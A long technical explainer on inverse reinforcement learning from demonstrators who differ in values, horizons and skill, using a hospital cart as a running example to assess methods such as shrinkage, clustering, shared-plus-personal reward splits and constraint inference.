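With B = 0.25, S = 1 and one run each, that covers departures of up to 1.2, or nearly 99% of drivers if quirks follow the bell curve. As the runs accumulate, the limit falls to 0.7, and 16% of drivers would be better off with their own data, although by then most of them would gain little from the switch. The driver whose true weight is 5 is outside the limit from the start. On average, the estimate for that driver is pulled toward the majority, leaving it 2.4 too low after one run and 0.6 too low after sixteen.

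Critics who say that shrinkage erases real minorities are therefore right about the mechanism. *Minimaxity under the half-Cauchy prior* (2024) proves that, under one standard model, shrinking with a half-Cauchy prior never has a larger expected total error than leaving the estimates alone, whatever the true values are. This guarantee doesn't answer the critics, because the total can fall while a few people's errors rise. The proof also requires at least seven people, so it doesn't apply to the five drivers.

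Raj reports that shrinkage helped 71.9% of raters and hurt 28.1%. It most strongly affects estimates for people who have given few ratings. If those people come mostly from underrepresented groups, the estimates of their views will move furthest towards everyone else's. Raj advises a separate audit of minority raters wherever rare but genuine extremes matter.

Complete pooling would treat these people even worse, because the driver's estimate would stay at 2 however many runs the driver supplied. With partial pooling, more data from a consistent minority moves their estimates away from the group mean, so the hospital should collect extra runs from any driver who looks unusual before deciding that the departure is noise. If it knows that the driver works nights, it can also give night porters their own group mean and shrink towards that. This requires several night porters and the right choice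 of division. When Raj checked whether age, gender, region, education, politics or fluency in English explained how people used the rating scale, only gender had a reliable effect, and it accounted for less than 2% of the variation in the height of their lines. Shrinking towards a demographic group's average would therefore have done little for the raters whom the overall average described poorly.

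## Inverse reinforcement learning that treats demonstrators as noisy copies or as a few types

A hospital that wants one setting for all its carts may not care how each driver differs from the group. It can treat the differences as errors around a single correct reward and average them out. If the drivers differ too much for that, it can sort them into a few types, each with its own reward. Both approaches estimate fewer numbers than partial pooling does, but each requires an assumption about people that data from five drivers can't confirm.

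### One true reward and many imperfect copies

Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, worked out what averaging can achieve. In their model, teacher i has weights wᵢ = μ + δᵢ, with δᵢ drawn independently at random for each teacher. Each teacher always acts perfectly on their own weights, so δᵢ is a lasting departure from μ. But it counts as error in the model, where every policy is judged by μ alone.

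They defend this with an analogy from the philosopher John Rawls. Competent speakers share a grammar but break it when distracted or when their memory fails, and people may likewise share moral rules that they follow only approximately. The analogy fits momentary noise better than consistent habits, such as a driver hugging the wall on every run.

The method applies ordinary IRL to everyone's pooled runs, using any algorithm that matches average features, such as maximum-entropy IRL. The benchmark is a policy that picks one teacher at random before each run and drives the whole run as that teacher would. Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, two policies with the same average features earn the same average reward under any weights, including the unknown true ones. With enough teachers and long enough runs, the cart therefore does about as well as a randomly chosen teacher. In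 the corridor, it could match the average by driving close to the wall on one run in five, or by keeping slightly left on every run.

How good is a random teacher? Let fᵢ be the average features of driver i's runs and f* those of the truly best policy. Driver i's policy is the best one under driver i's own weights, so it scores at least as well there as the truly best policy does. Rearranging that inequality gives

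μ · (f* − fᵢ) ≤ δᵢ · (fᵢ − f*).

The left side is the true reward the driver loses, and it can't exceed what the driver's noise makes up for. Small noise therefore causes only a small loss, but each extra feature gives the noise another way to add to it. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the expected gap between a random teacher and the best policy grows at most in proportion to the number of features, and that it rises with the noise. They also give an example in which it grows that fast. Adding teachers doesn't close the gap, because the average performance of people who each drive slightly badly is still slightly bad.

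### Why more drivers may not help

Noothigattu and colleagues use an example with only three actions to show that sometimes no algorithm can find the best policy, even with a large crowd of demonstrators. The version below adds numbers and a corridor. The true weights are 1 on speed and 1 on smoothness.

| Run | Speed | Smoothness | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Fast | 1 | −0.45 | 0.55 |
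| Gentle | −0.45 | 1 | 0.55 |

Each driver's two weights are normally distributed around 1 with a standard deviation of 1. A driver chooses the balanced run only if both weights are positive and neither is more than 1.9 times the other. About a third of drivers choose it, and the rest split equally between the fast and gentle runs. The hospital will therefore see each run chosen about equally often, however many drivers it films, even though the balanced run is worth nearly twice as much as either of the others. A randomly chosen driver earns 0.7 on average.

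An analyst who knew the shape of the noise could still infer the true weights from those shares. The proof prevents this by adding two features that assign the same speed and smoothness scores to the runs in a different order. If the scores are chosen suitably, two different hospitals would then produce the same three equal shares. The true weights fall on the original features in one hospital, where the balanced run is best, and on the added features in the other, where the fast run is best.

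A third hospital could be built the same way, with the gentle run as the best one. The cart gets the same data in all three hospitals, so it must behave the same way in each. Its probabilities of choosing the three runs add up to one, so in at least one hospital it chooses the best run no more than a third of the time, which is no better than copying a random driver. The paper proves this worst case for any algorithm, even one given the exact policies of infinitely many teachers. Noothigattu and colleagues say they spent significant effort trying to prove the opposite.

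Studying more drivers would therefore reduce only the hospital's sampling error. The hospital would know more precisely that the shares are equal, but it couldn't tell from equal shares which run is best. It might find out by watching the same drivers choose among other runs, or by asking how strongly they prefer one.

Such cases have to be built on purpose. In randomly generated problems with a single decision, the best action is very likely to be the most popular one, and an algorithm can often find it even when it isn't. The paper's algorithm for single decisions searches for weights that predict the observed share of teachers choosing each action. Noothigattu and colleagues tested it by simulating 500 teachers choosing among three actions like those in the table, without the extra features, and repeating this 1,000 times for each setting. Picking the most popular action failed whenever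 less than a third of teachers chose the balanced action. Over much of that range, the algorithm found the balanced action every time, even in settings where hardly any teacher chose it. It failed only when almost no weights favoured that action or the noise was very large.

An even split between fast and gentle drivers suggests that the true weights balance speed and gentleness. Under those weights, the balanced run is best even if almost nobody drives it. This reasoning requires the noise to be normally distributed with equal variance on every feature. If the fast and gentle drivers want different things, the balanced run may satisfy neither group.

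### Sorting demonstrators into types

Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, handle camps by giving each one a reward of its own. Nobody tells the algorithm which run belongs to which camp, so it alternates between two guesses, a procedure known as expectation-maximisation (EM). The analyst chooses the number of types, K, and the algorithm starts with a random reward and a random share of the runs for each type. It then repeats two steps:

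1. For each run, calculate the probability that it came from each type, by multiplying the type's share by the probability of the run's actions under the type's reward.
2. Reset each type's share to its average probability across the runs, and refit its reward by IRL, counting each run in proportion to its probability of belonging there.

Suppose wall-huggers currently account for 20% of runs, and a new run is four times as probable under their reward as under the other one. Multiplying each type's share by the run's relative probability gives 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 for wall-huggers and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for the other type, so the run counts as half a run for each in the next round of IRL. When a newcomer drives, the same calculation gives the probability that they belong to each type, and the cart acts on the average of the types' rewards, weighted by those probabilities.

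The algorithm sorts runs rather than drivers, because the same driver might be heading calmly to the shops one day and rushing to a meeting the next. A hospital that knows who drove each run should multiply the probabilities of all of a driver's runs under each type before comparing the types. Otherwise it may sort one person's good and bad days into different types and mistake them for different people.

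K is hard to choose because extra types never reduce the best achievable fit, and with as many types as runs, every run can have the reward that suits it best. A year later, Choi and Kim, in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, removed the need to fix K in advance. Their prior, a Dirichlet process, lets a run join an existing type with probability proportional to the number of runs already in it, or start a new type with probability proportional to a constant α. This favors large types, so the prior discourages splitting without forbidding it. The fit to the data then adjusts these odds. The analyst still has to choose α.

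They compared the methods on a simulated three-lane motorway with three kinds of driver. The loss below is the reward a driver would give up by following a policy trained on the inferred reward instead of the driver's own best policy.

| Method | Types found, on average | Average loss | Loss for a new run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate fit for each run | – | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| EM, at most 3 types | 2.2 | 4.53 | 4.14 |
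| EM, at most 6 types | 3.1 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Dirichlet process, flat prior on rewards | 3.3 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Dirichlet process, bell-curve prior on rewards | 3.1 | 0.36 | 0.30 |

EM did worst when it was limited to the correct number of types. It often settled on a poor solution that merged drivers with different aims, and extra types helped it recover. Both versions of EM did worse than fitting each run separately.

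Clustering also needs a fair amount of data before it helps. In a second test, on an 8-by-8 grid with three reward functions, Choi and Kim varied the number of 40-step runs per reward function from 2 to 12. With few runs, neither clustering method did noticeably better than separate fits, because neither could identify which runs belonged together. The groups are therefore least reliable when each person has supplied little data, which is when researchers have the most reason to group people.

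### Shared meanings, different priorities

Two drivers may agree that one run was safer and another quicker, and still disagree about which was better. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, build this distinction into the clustering. Everyone shares one reward function per value, such as safety or comfort, which defines how well each action serves that value. Each group has its own weights on the values, which sum to one.

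To learn both parts, the algorithm asks each person which of two runs better serves each value and which run they prefer overall. It uses the first answers to fit the shared definitions and the second to fit the groups' weights. It assigns each person to the group whose weights best reproduce that person's preferences, refits, and repeats. It also asks for new comparisons of runs that its current policies generate. For the hospital, "Which run was safer?" is easy to ask alongside "Which run do you prefer?", and if people disagreed only on the second question, that would suggest their priorities differ.

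The number of groups comes from a trade-off, up to a maximum that the designer sets. Representativeness is the average share of a person's preferences that their group's weights reproduce. Conciseness is the share of comparisons on which the two most similar groups disagree, so it is low when two groups are near-duplicates. The algorithm looks for a low value of

(1 − representativeness) / (1 + conciseness).

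Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested this on two simulated societies. In the first, 15 firefighters weighed professional practice against getting close to the people in danger, and three firefighters shared each of five sets of weights. In the second, 28 drivers weighed reaching their destination, safety and comfort, and two drivers shared each of 14 sets of weights. Every simulated person supplied 200 comparisons of each kind, half of them kept for testing. The table gives averages over ten repetitions.

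| | Firefighters | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| True sets of weights | 5 | 14 |
| Groups found | 4 or 5 | 4 to 6 |
| Overall preferences reproduced | 97% | 91% |
| Judgments about single values reproduced | 95–97% | 75–89% |

An existing method that learns several rewards without grouping people reproduced 92% and 89% of overall preferences when each person was assigned the candidate weights that fit them best. So about five groups could describe 14 kinds of driver fairly well, which is encouraging for anyone who needs a short list of cart settings. But the groups were not the true types, and the two most similar groups typically disagreed on only about one comparison in twenty. Some groups had different weights but produced identical driving.

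The simulation also gave everyone the same definitions of the values. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that people nearly agree on what values mean, and cite medicine as a field where they do. In a real hospital, a nurse and a porter might mean different things by a safe run, and the model would have to account for that difference outside the shared definitions.

### How one driver becomes a type

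All of these methods allow a type to have only one member. With K = 2, EM on five drivers will tend to put the wall-hugger in one type and the other four drivers in the second, because that split fits the data best.

The Dirichlet process only weakly discourages giving one unusual driver a separate type. If all of a driver's runs are treated as one record and α is 1, the prior odds are 4 to 1 that the wall-hugger joins the other four. If the wall-hugger has made one run, and it is three times as probable under a new reward as under the others' reward, the odds still favour joining them. Ten runs might together be a thousand times as probable under a new reward, which would make the odds 250 to 1 in favour of a separate type. Those runs are good evidence that this driver differs from the other four, but they are not evidence about whether any sixth person drives the same way.

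The trade-off used by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues does not prevent this either, because it ignores group size. If one set of weights reproduces all the preferences of four drivers and 60% of a fifth's, representativeness is 92%. Putting the fifth driver in a separate group, with weights that reproduce all of that driver's preferences, raises representativeness to 100% and lowers the score to zero, the best possible value.

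A type can even form around an accident. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues illustrate their IRL method with a single path across a 5-by-5 grid that misses the puddles. The path could be one of many equally short routes to the goal, but the method infers a dislike of puddles because that makes the observed path more probable. A cluster with only one run would be assigned values in the same way. Before giving a type its own cart setting, the hospital should check how many different people belong to it and whether it reappears when one of them is left out.

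### Same values, different horizons

Drivers who want the same things can also behave differently because some plan further ahead than others. IRL usually represents this with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. Slowing down for a wet patch might lose a driver one point now but avoid a loss of three points ten steps later. With γ = 0.95, avoiding that loss is worth 1.8 points today, so the driver slows down. With γ = 0.85, it is worth 0.6, so the driver carries on. A clustering algorithm that uses one discount factor for everybody would wrongly separate these drivers into a type that cares about wet floors and a type that doesn't.

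This kind of variety is useful if the analyst knows the discount factors. A single driver's behaviour leaves the reward badly underdetermined, even with exact knowledge of how often the driver takes each action in each place. One could add a bonus for being at any spot in the corridor and subtract its discounted value from the reward for arriving there, and the driving would stay the same. That leaves one free number for every state, or situation the cart can be in. A second driver with the same reward but a different horizon would discount the bonus differently, so most of these adjustments would change that driver's behaviour, and the analyst could rule them out. Different surroundings, such as a slippery floor, can have the same effect.

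*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives an exact test for when two such demonstrators are enough to identify the reward. The test arranges the discount factors and the probabilities of moving between states in a matrix. The reward is identifiable, apart from a constant added everywhere, if and only if the matrix's rank (its number of independent columns) is one less than twice the number of states. In 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states, the rank was always 35, as the test requires. On a 100-cell grid, two demonstrators were enough when they differed only in their discount factor, or only in how often their moves went astray (40% or 20% of the time).

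Some rewards cannot be identified, however many experts are observed. If part of the situation changes on its own, as the weather does, a bonus for good weather doesn't affect anyone's decisions, so no behaviour can reveal it. Rolland and colleagues added wind to the grid and found that experts beyond the fourth did not narrow down the reward any further. The reward they recovered was wrong in places but still produced the right policy under new wind conditions. Their model of a company's investments also had a part that changed on its own, but knowing that the reward was a weighted sum of three features made it fully identifiable.

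They also point out that one expert could replace several if the surroundings change and the expert adapts. The hospital could therefore film each of its five drivers in a second corridor or with a heavier cart. This would further narrow down each driver's own reward, but not how much of it the other drivers share.

In practice nobody knows how far ahead a porter plans. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) infer a common reward and each person's discount factor together. Their two algorithms try different sets of discount factors and, for each set, look for a reward that explains all the behaviour. If the set is wrong, sometimes no reward fits, which exposes the error, but sometimes a wrong reward fits and is unique up to a constant.

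The tests used three small simulated tasks. With three experts, a search in steps of 0.01 found that only the true discount factors allowed any reward to fit. With two experts in the simplest task, every pair of discount factors allowed a reward that fit, and about 40% of those rewards worked badly in new tasks. Even with three experts, the search could identify the true discount factors only because it had each expert's exact policy. With a few filmed runs instead, many more combinations would fit.

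Both papers assume that everyone has the same reward. Yao and colleagues leave for later work the case where horizons and rewards both vary, so the hospital can't use their algorithms to find out whether a driver who ignores the wet floor is short-sighted or doesn't mind slipping.

### Same values, different skill

Differences in skill raise the same problem, and the rarest behaviour can be the best. If only one of five drivers knows a shortcut, an algorithm that fits the average will assign the shortcut a low value.

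*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) avoids averaging. For each demonstrator, the analyst specifies a number ε, the most reward that person could be losing through imperfect behaviour. The method then finds every reward function under which the best possible policy would beat that person by at most ε. The reward functions that pass this test for every demonstrator form the feasible reward set. Adding a demonstrator can never enlarge this set, and one who visits new places is certain to shrink it if their ε is small enough.

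This can work even if no demonstrator is close to perfect, as long as their combined knowledge covers enough. Kim and colleagues tested it on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcuts. In one version, each demonstrator knew a single shortcut and took the ordinary route everywhere else. In another, the first knew one shortcut, the second two, and so on up to an expert who knew them all. Each demonstrator supplied 100 runs, and ε was 0.1 throughout. The table shows how far the truly best policy fell short of optimal under the inferred reward, so zero is ideal.

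| What demonstrators know | Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shortcut each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One shortcut each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |
| One more shortcut each time | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| One more shortcut each time | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |

Maximum-entropy IRL gained almost nothing from 20 people who each knew something different, because it gives high reward to whatever the demonstrators do often. The same pattern appeared with a small language model on sums that require up to five calculator tools, with five demonstrators who each knew one tool. The reward from the feasible-set method ranked a correct answer above a nearly correct one 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for maximum entropy and 50% for guessing.

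Someone has to choose ε. If it is too small, the method may rule out the true reward, and if it is too large, the method rules out almost nothing. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with a generous value and lowering it while watching performance on held-out data, and they list finding a better way to choose it as future work.

The method also assumes one true reward for everybody and doesn't detect when that is false. A reward function that scores everything equally makes every driver perfect, so the feasible set is never empty, however much the drivers disagree. If the hospital assumes all five drivers are nearly perfect, the surviving rewards are those under which hugging the wall and avoiding it score almost the same. If it gives the wall-hugger alone a large ε, rewards that penalise the wall survive too, but the hospital has then decided, before looking at the runs, that the fifth driver's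 habit may be a lack of skill.

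## Inverse reinforcement learning that splits reward into shared and personal parts

Sorting drivers into types gives each type a complete reward of its own, even if it differs from the others only over the left wall. Several methods instead write each driver's reward as a sum,

Rᵢ(s, a) = G(s, a) + Pᵢ(s, a),

where s is the situation, a is the action, G is the shared part and Pᵢ is driver i's personal part. This is the earlier split of weights into μ and δᵢ, except that neural networks can learn both parts, so nobody has to list features such as distance from the wall in advance.

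That freedom makes the old ambiguity worse, because an analyst can now move any function of the situation and the action, rather than just one number per feature, between the shared and personal parts without changing the fit. Each method therefore needs an extra rule to choose among the splits that fit equally well, and that rule largely determines what counts as shared.

### One task, several styles

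The approach goes back to Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*. They give the example of tennis players, who all want to win, though some serve and rush to the net while others wait to counter-punch. Their model gives all demonstrators the same task reward and adds a strategy reward for each style. It assumes that demonstrators put the task first, so every style does nearly as well at the task as possible.

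The method builds on adversarial IRL, which trains a reward and a policy against each other. The policy produces runs, and a classifier estimates whether each action came from a demonstrator or the policy. The classifier computes this estimate from the reward, so training it raises the reward for whatever demonstrators do more often than the policy does. The policy then trains on the new reward, and the two steps repeat.

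Chen and colleagues first considered learning a complete reward for each style and pulling all of them towards a common reward, which would gradually collect what they shared. This is a form of distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce the outputs of others. But early in training the common reward contains nothing useful, so pulling the others towards it hinders their learning. They therefore defined each style's reward as the sum of a shared task reward and a strategy reward specific to that style. The classifier's errors train the task reward directly, whichever style the runs come from, and a penalty keeps the strategy rewards small. The penalty is smaller when a preference that all styles share is in the task reward instead of being repeated in every strategy reward.

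The penalty selects the split, so its exact form matters. In the earlier example where one of the five drivers was an outlier, a penalty on the squares of the personal parts is lowest when the shared weight is the mean, 2.0, and a penalty on their absolute size is lowest when it is the median, 1.0. (The formula in the paper, read literally, uses the absolute size, although Chen and colleagues call it L2 regularisation, which usually means squares.)

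Tests of the method used two simulated machines, a cart balancing a pole and a one-legged hopper. The numbers below are correlations between the learned rewards and the true ones.

| Reward | Split into task and strategy | Ordinary adversarial IRL |
|---|---|---|
| Task, pole (20 styles) | 0.998 | 0.51 |
| Task, hopper (2 styles) | 0.943 | 0.89 |
| Strategy, pole (average) | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Strategy, hopping | 0.85 | 0.80 |
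| Strategy, crawling | 0.93 | 0.82 |

The pole example shows why it helps to have demonstrators with different styles. Some lean the pole left and others lean it right, so they share only a preference for keeping it near upright, and the learned task reward peaks there. If every demonstrator had leaned it left, nothing in the data would have placed the peak in the middle. The simulated demonstrators also suited the method, because Chen and colleagues trained them on the task reward plus a bonus for behaving differently, so their true rewards were sums of the kind the model assumes.

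In a third test, ten students demonstrated push, slice and topspin strokes by moving a robot arm by hand to return table-tennis balls. After 30 minutes of training per stroke, the robot hit 83% of the balls. It returned 90% with topspin, its best stroke. The learned task reward averaged 1.48 for the recorded returns and 1.28 for copies edited to make the return fail.

But every student was told to demonstrate all three strokes, and the algorithm received the stroke labels. Each strategy reward therefore describes a stroke, using pooled demonstrations from ten people. The experiment shows that the method can separate a topspin from a slice, which is easier than finding one student's habits in a small set of recordings.

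### A large general network and a small personal one

Chang, Kyi and colleagues (2026), in *Do as the Romans Do*, want the shared part for its own sake. Pedestrians at a junction head in different directions but all obey the crossing signal, and a robot that learned only the second fact would be a good starting point for many jobs. Their method, General Reward Inference and Disentanglement (GRID), needs a record of who acted, in what situation, what they did and how much reward they got. It then works as follows:

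1. Each person gets an embedding, a list of one or two numbers that starts out random and changes during training.
2. A general network predicts a reward from the situation and the action alone.
3. A personal network makes its own prediction from the situation, the action and the person's embedding. The two predictions add up to the total.
4. Three losses, or measures of error, train everything together.
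5. A new agent trains on the general reward only, and can later be adapted to a particular task.

The reconstruction loss is the squared difference between the predicted total and the reward the person really got. For the embedding loss, another network tries to recover the embedding from the situation, the action and the predicted total, which forces the embedding to carry information about that person. The emphasis loss is

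−exp(G) / (exp(G) + exp(P)),

which is lowest when the general reward is much larger than the personal one. The first two losses depend on G and P only through their sum, so they can't favour one split over another. The emphasis loss can, and so can the size of the personal network, which Chang and colleagues deliberately keep small.

Chang and colleagues compared the learned parts of the reward with the true ones in two small tests. In the first, a game world of 8 by 8 squares, three agents collected wood, stone or diamonds, and all lost points for stepping on lava. The general reward penalized lava, and the personal rewards covered the three kinds of treasure. The second test, with simple curves, tells us more about how the method works because they also ran it with parts of the method removed.

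### Three drivers on a motorway

The main test used a simulated four-lane road. Three agents earned reward for speed and lost it for collisions, and each also earned a small bonus for driving in its favourite lane. The first agent favoured lane 0, the second lane 1 and the third lane 2, while none favoured lane 3. Chang and colleagues trained a driver on GRID's general reward and compared it with two drivers that learned from the same three agents' runs, one by copying their actions (imitation) and one by adversarial IRL. They scored all three drivers on the true shared reward over 50 test runs.

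| | GRID | Imitation | Adversarial IRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return (total reward) | 34.7 | 29.8 | 28.8 |
| Steps before the run ended | 37.9 | 31.7 | 30.4 |
| Lane-use entropy (maximum 2) | 1.98 | 1.93 | 1.89 |
| Time in lane 1 | 29% | 36% | 38% |
| Time in lane 3 | 22% | 15% | 12% |

Entropy measures how evenly a driver uses the lanes, and a value of 2 means the driver spends a quarter of the time in each. Chang and colleagues describe the other two drivers as showing severe mode-averaging, meaning that when given conflicting examples, they settle in the middle of the three preferred lanes. The lane percentages support a milder version of this claim, because all three drivers used every lane and their entropies are close together.

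GRID's driver lasted longer than the agents it learned from, which averaged 33.0 steps. However, GRID had access to the agents' actual rewards, while the other methods had only their behavior. Knowing the exact penalty for a collision would help in training any driver, whether or not the rewards are split. A fairer comparison would train a driver on the plain average of the three known rewards. The lane bonus was 0.1, against a multiplier of 1.0 for speed, so the average would include a bonus of only about 0.03 for each of lanes 0, 1 and 2. None of the reported baselines uses this average, so it isn't clear how much of the gain in return comes from separating the rewards.

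Chang and colleagues then adapted each driver to lane 3. This extra training rewarded only being in lane 3 and penalised straying too far from the driver's earlier behaviour. For comparison, they also adapted a driver trained for lane 0 in the same way, and trained another from scratch on the true rewards in the time the others had to adapt.

| Starting point | Return | Steps in lane 3, as a share of the longest possible run |
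|---|---|---|
| GRID's general reward | 34.9 | 35% |
| A specialist in lane 0 | 34.0 | 30% |
| Imitation | 29.9 | 27% |
| Adversarial IRL | 24.3 | 19% |
| Nothing (from scratch) | 22.1 | 23% |

GRID adapted best and kept its safe driving, but its return was indistinguishable from the lane 0 specialist's, given standard errors of 1.0 and 1.6. Learning from one consistent driver's reward, including the quirk, was nearly as good a preparation as learning from the shared part. Chang and colleagues attribute this to a single bias being easier to unlearn than three conflicting ones. If they are right, a hospital that plans to retrain its cart for each ward may lose little by starting from a single driver whose reward it knows.

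### Why a constant matters when a run can end early

Moving a constant c from the personal rewards to the shared one leaves the fit unchanged, but it can change how an agent trained on the shared reward behaves. In the setting that Rolland and colleagues study, a leftover constant does no harm, because their tasks go on forever and every policy collects the same extra amount. In a run that can end after T steps, the constant adds

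c × (1 − γᵀ) / (1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor. This depends on T, so the agent has a reason to change how long the run lasts.

Suppose the true shared reward for the cart is 0 for an ordinary step, +2 for delivering and −10 for hitting a parked bed, and that either delivering or hitting a bed ends the run. Delivery takes 30 steps, and there is a bed 5 steps away. Ignoring discounting, delivery earns 2 and the collision earns −10. If the learned general reward adds a constant −1 to every step, delivery earns −28 and the collision −15, so a cart trained on it would head for the bed. If the constant is +1, the cart would earn the most by never ending the run, because every extra step adds 1.

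Chang and colleagues say that nothing in GRID penalises such an offset. The emphasis loss even favours a positive one, because it depends only on the difference G − P, and moving a constant from the personal part to the general part widens that difference by twice the constant.

Their remedy is to rescale the general reward to run from −1 to 1 before training an agent on it. This removes arbitrary offsets, but it doesn't restore the original zero. In the cart example, −10 becomes −1, +2 becomes 1, and the 0 for an ordinary step becomes 0.67, so the cart would earn 0.67 for every step it delayed the delivery. This problem doesn't show up on the motorway, because a driver there is supposed to keep going as long as possible. A hospital would have to set the zero another way, for instance by assigning a slightly negative reward to standing still in an empty corridor.

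### What decides the split

In the test with simple curves, Chang and colleagues gave three agents the rewards cos(x) + x, cos(x) and cos(x) − x. GRID found a cosine (plus an offset) for the general reward and a straight line for each agent's personal reward. The general network had 1,024 units per layer and the personal one had 4.

They then gave the personal network 1,024 units as well and removed the emphasis loss. The general reward collapsed to zero everywhere, and the personal network reproduced each agent's whole reward. This is unsurprising, since the personal network receives all the general network's inputs plus the agent's identity. When they restored the emphasis loss but left the personal network large, some of the cosine returned to the general reward and some stayed in the personal ones. The designers used the same data for all of these versions but changed their assumption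 about how much a personal part can hold.

A small network limits how complicated the personal part can be, but doesn't ensure that it captures only what is personal. In this test the shared curve is wavy and the personal ones are straight, so the limit favours the intended answer but doesn't fully determine it. A general reward of cos(x) + x with personal rewards of 0, −x and −2x fits just as well, and its personal parts are also straight lines.

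The corridor could easily show the reverse pattern. All five drivers might keep a fixed distance from the wall, which is simple and shared, while one of them also slows down near ward doors, but only at mealtimes with a full cart. A very small personal network may be unable to represent that habit. The general network has no input for who is driving, so its best fit is to apply the habit to everybody at a fifth of its strength. The cart would then slow down a little at mealtimes, a behaviour that none of the drivers showed.

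For simpler models, there are proofs of when a split is correct. *Personalized PCA* (Shi and Al Kontar, 2022) shows that shared and unique principal components, the main directions in which a set of measurements varies, can be recovered from several sources under mild conditions. One condition, called misalignment, is that the unique components must not all point the same way. *Triple Component Matrix Factorization* (2024) explains that the data can't distinguish a "unique" component present in every source from a shared one. If the same trainer taught all five drivers to hug the wall, no network could reveal from their driving that the rest of the hospital doesn't. These proofs concern patterns in measurements, and GRID has no comparable guarantee for rewards.

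### Agreeing on the criteria

Another way to limit the personal part is to let experts differ only in their priorities. In *Learning From Diverse Experts*, a workshop paper at the ICLR machine-learning conference, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) infer a separate reward for each expert on each criterion, such as speed or comfort. They penalize differences between experts in these rewards, which pushes the rewards towards what they call reward consensus. The experts may still weigh the criteria differently, and another network can estimate those priorities for runs without labels. Yang and colleagues report that the method was competitive when labels were few and noisy, and came close to the experts' performance when every run had a label.

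This resembles the value-systems method described earlier. Because the experts share the meaning of each criterion, the learned rewards can apply to a new person with new priorities, though GRID would need further training to learn them.

The restriction is a problem when a habit doesn't fit any criterion. If the hospital lists speed, safety and comfort, the wall-hugger can only be represented as someone who weighs those three unusually, perhaps a person who cares a great deal about safety. A cart that followed those priorities might crawl through every crossing. Chen and colleagues' strategy rewards and GRID's personal network could record the liking for the wall directly.

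### Prohibitions that everyone shares

Some shared norms are prohibitions, which are hard to infer from people who obey them. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) infer one set of forbidden places that applies to everyone and a separate set of preference weights for each type of person. Their method, MOCI, uses maximum-entropy IRL but assigns probability zero to any run that enters a forbidden place.

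MOCI sorts the runs into types by expectation-maximisation and refits each type's weights, much as the clustering methods do. It then calculates, for every place that no demonstrator visited, how much more probable the observed runs would become if that place were forbidden. It forbids the place with the largest gain and repeats until the gain falls below a threshold.

Forbidding an unvisited place can never make the observed runs less probable, because it only removes alternatives that nobody took. With one type of driver, if the model predicted that a share p of runs would pass through a place and none did, forbidding it multiplies the probability of every observed run by 1/(1 − p). The log-likelihood per run rises by −ln(1 − p). At a threshold of 0.05, MOCI forbids any unvisited place that the model predicted at least 5% of runs would cross, and at a threshold of 2, it forbids those predicted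 for at least 86% of runs.

Shah and colleagues tested this on a grid with patches of grass, rock and water, where nobody could enter the water. One simulated expert preferred grass and the other rock, and each supplied ten runs from the top-left corner to the bottom-right. MOCI received the 20 runs shuffled and unlabeled. It correctly inferred that one type liked grass and the other rock, and it marked the water as forbidden. It also marked several ordinary squares as forbidden, such as one near the top right, because neither expert had happened to cross them.

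In a larger check with 50 sets of demonstrations, about one in eight of the inferred prohibitions was false, and MOCI found 96% of the real ones. Treating everybody as a single type gave almost the same results:

| | One type | Two types |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred prohibitions that were real | 86% | 87% |
| Real prohibitions found | 94% | 96% |

The differences are small compared with the variation between repeats. On this grid, accounting for people's different tastes did little to help MOCI learn the rules they shared.

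The false prohibitions partly reflect how MOCI's threshold works. Shah and colleagues divide the gain by the number of runs so that one setting suits datasets of any size. But a place that every run misses is more likely to be prohibited when there are more runs. If each run has a 5% chance of crossing an allowed place, the chance that every run misses it is 36% with 20 runs but only 0.6% with 100. MOCI uses the same threshold in both cases. False prohibitions still become rarer with more data, because more runs visit more places.

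MOCI can also miss real prohibitions. It considers only places that nobody entered, so after a single violation it will never treat a place as prohibited. Suppose the hospital treats "in the crossing without having stopped" as a place. If one driver rolled through once in a thousand runs, MOCI could not infer the rule that drivers must stop. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the method handles only absolute prohibitions and that someone has to choose the number of types in advance.

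### Telling "nobody did" from "nobody may"

Methods that learn rules in words make the same mistake. In Oldenburg and Tan's simulations, a newcomer watched three experienced agents that followed five norms, and considered 68 possible norms. It learned 83% of the real norms, but only 32% of the norms it came to believe in were real. One false norm forbade moving when the river was more than 55% dirty, a level it never reached because the agents kept cleaning it. Oldenburg and Tan call such cases accidentally fulfilled prohibitions. Some other errors were less serious, since the newcomer often learned several overlapping versions of one real norm.

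One remedy is to watch people do different tasks. A kitchen robot should not break plates whether it is making toast or washing up, and Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) use this idea in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* to learn one constraint from several tasks. They assume that the reward for each task is known, so if an expert passes up a way of earning more reward, the likely reason is a constraint. Because the shared constraint applies to every task, it can't forbid a place merely because nobody had a reason to go there during one of them. The hospital, for example, could send its drivers to the pharmacy, the laundry and the kitchens. A strip of floor that they avoid on all three routes, even when crossing it would be quicker, is a much better candidate for a prohibition than one that lies off the way to a single ward.

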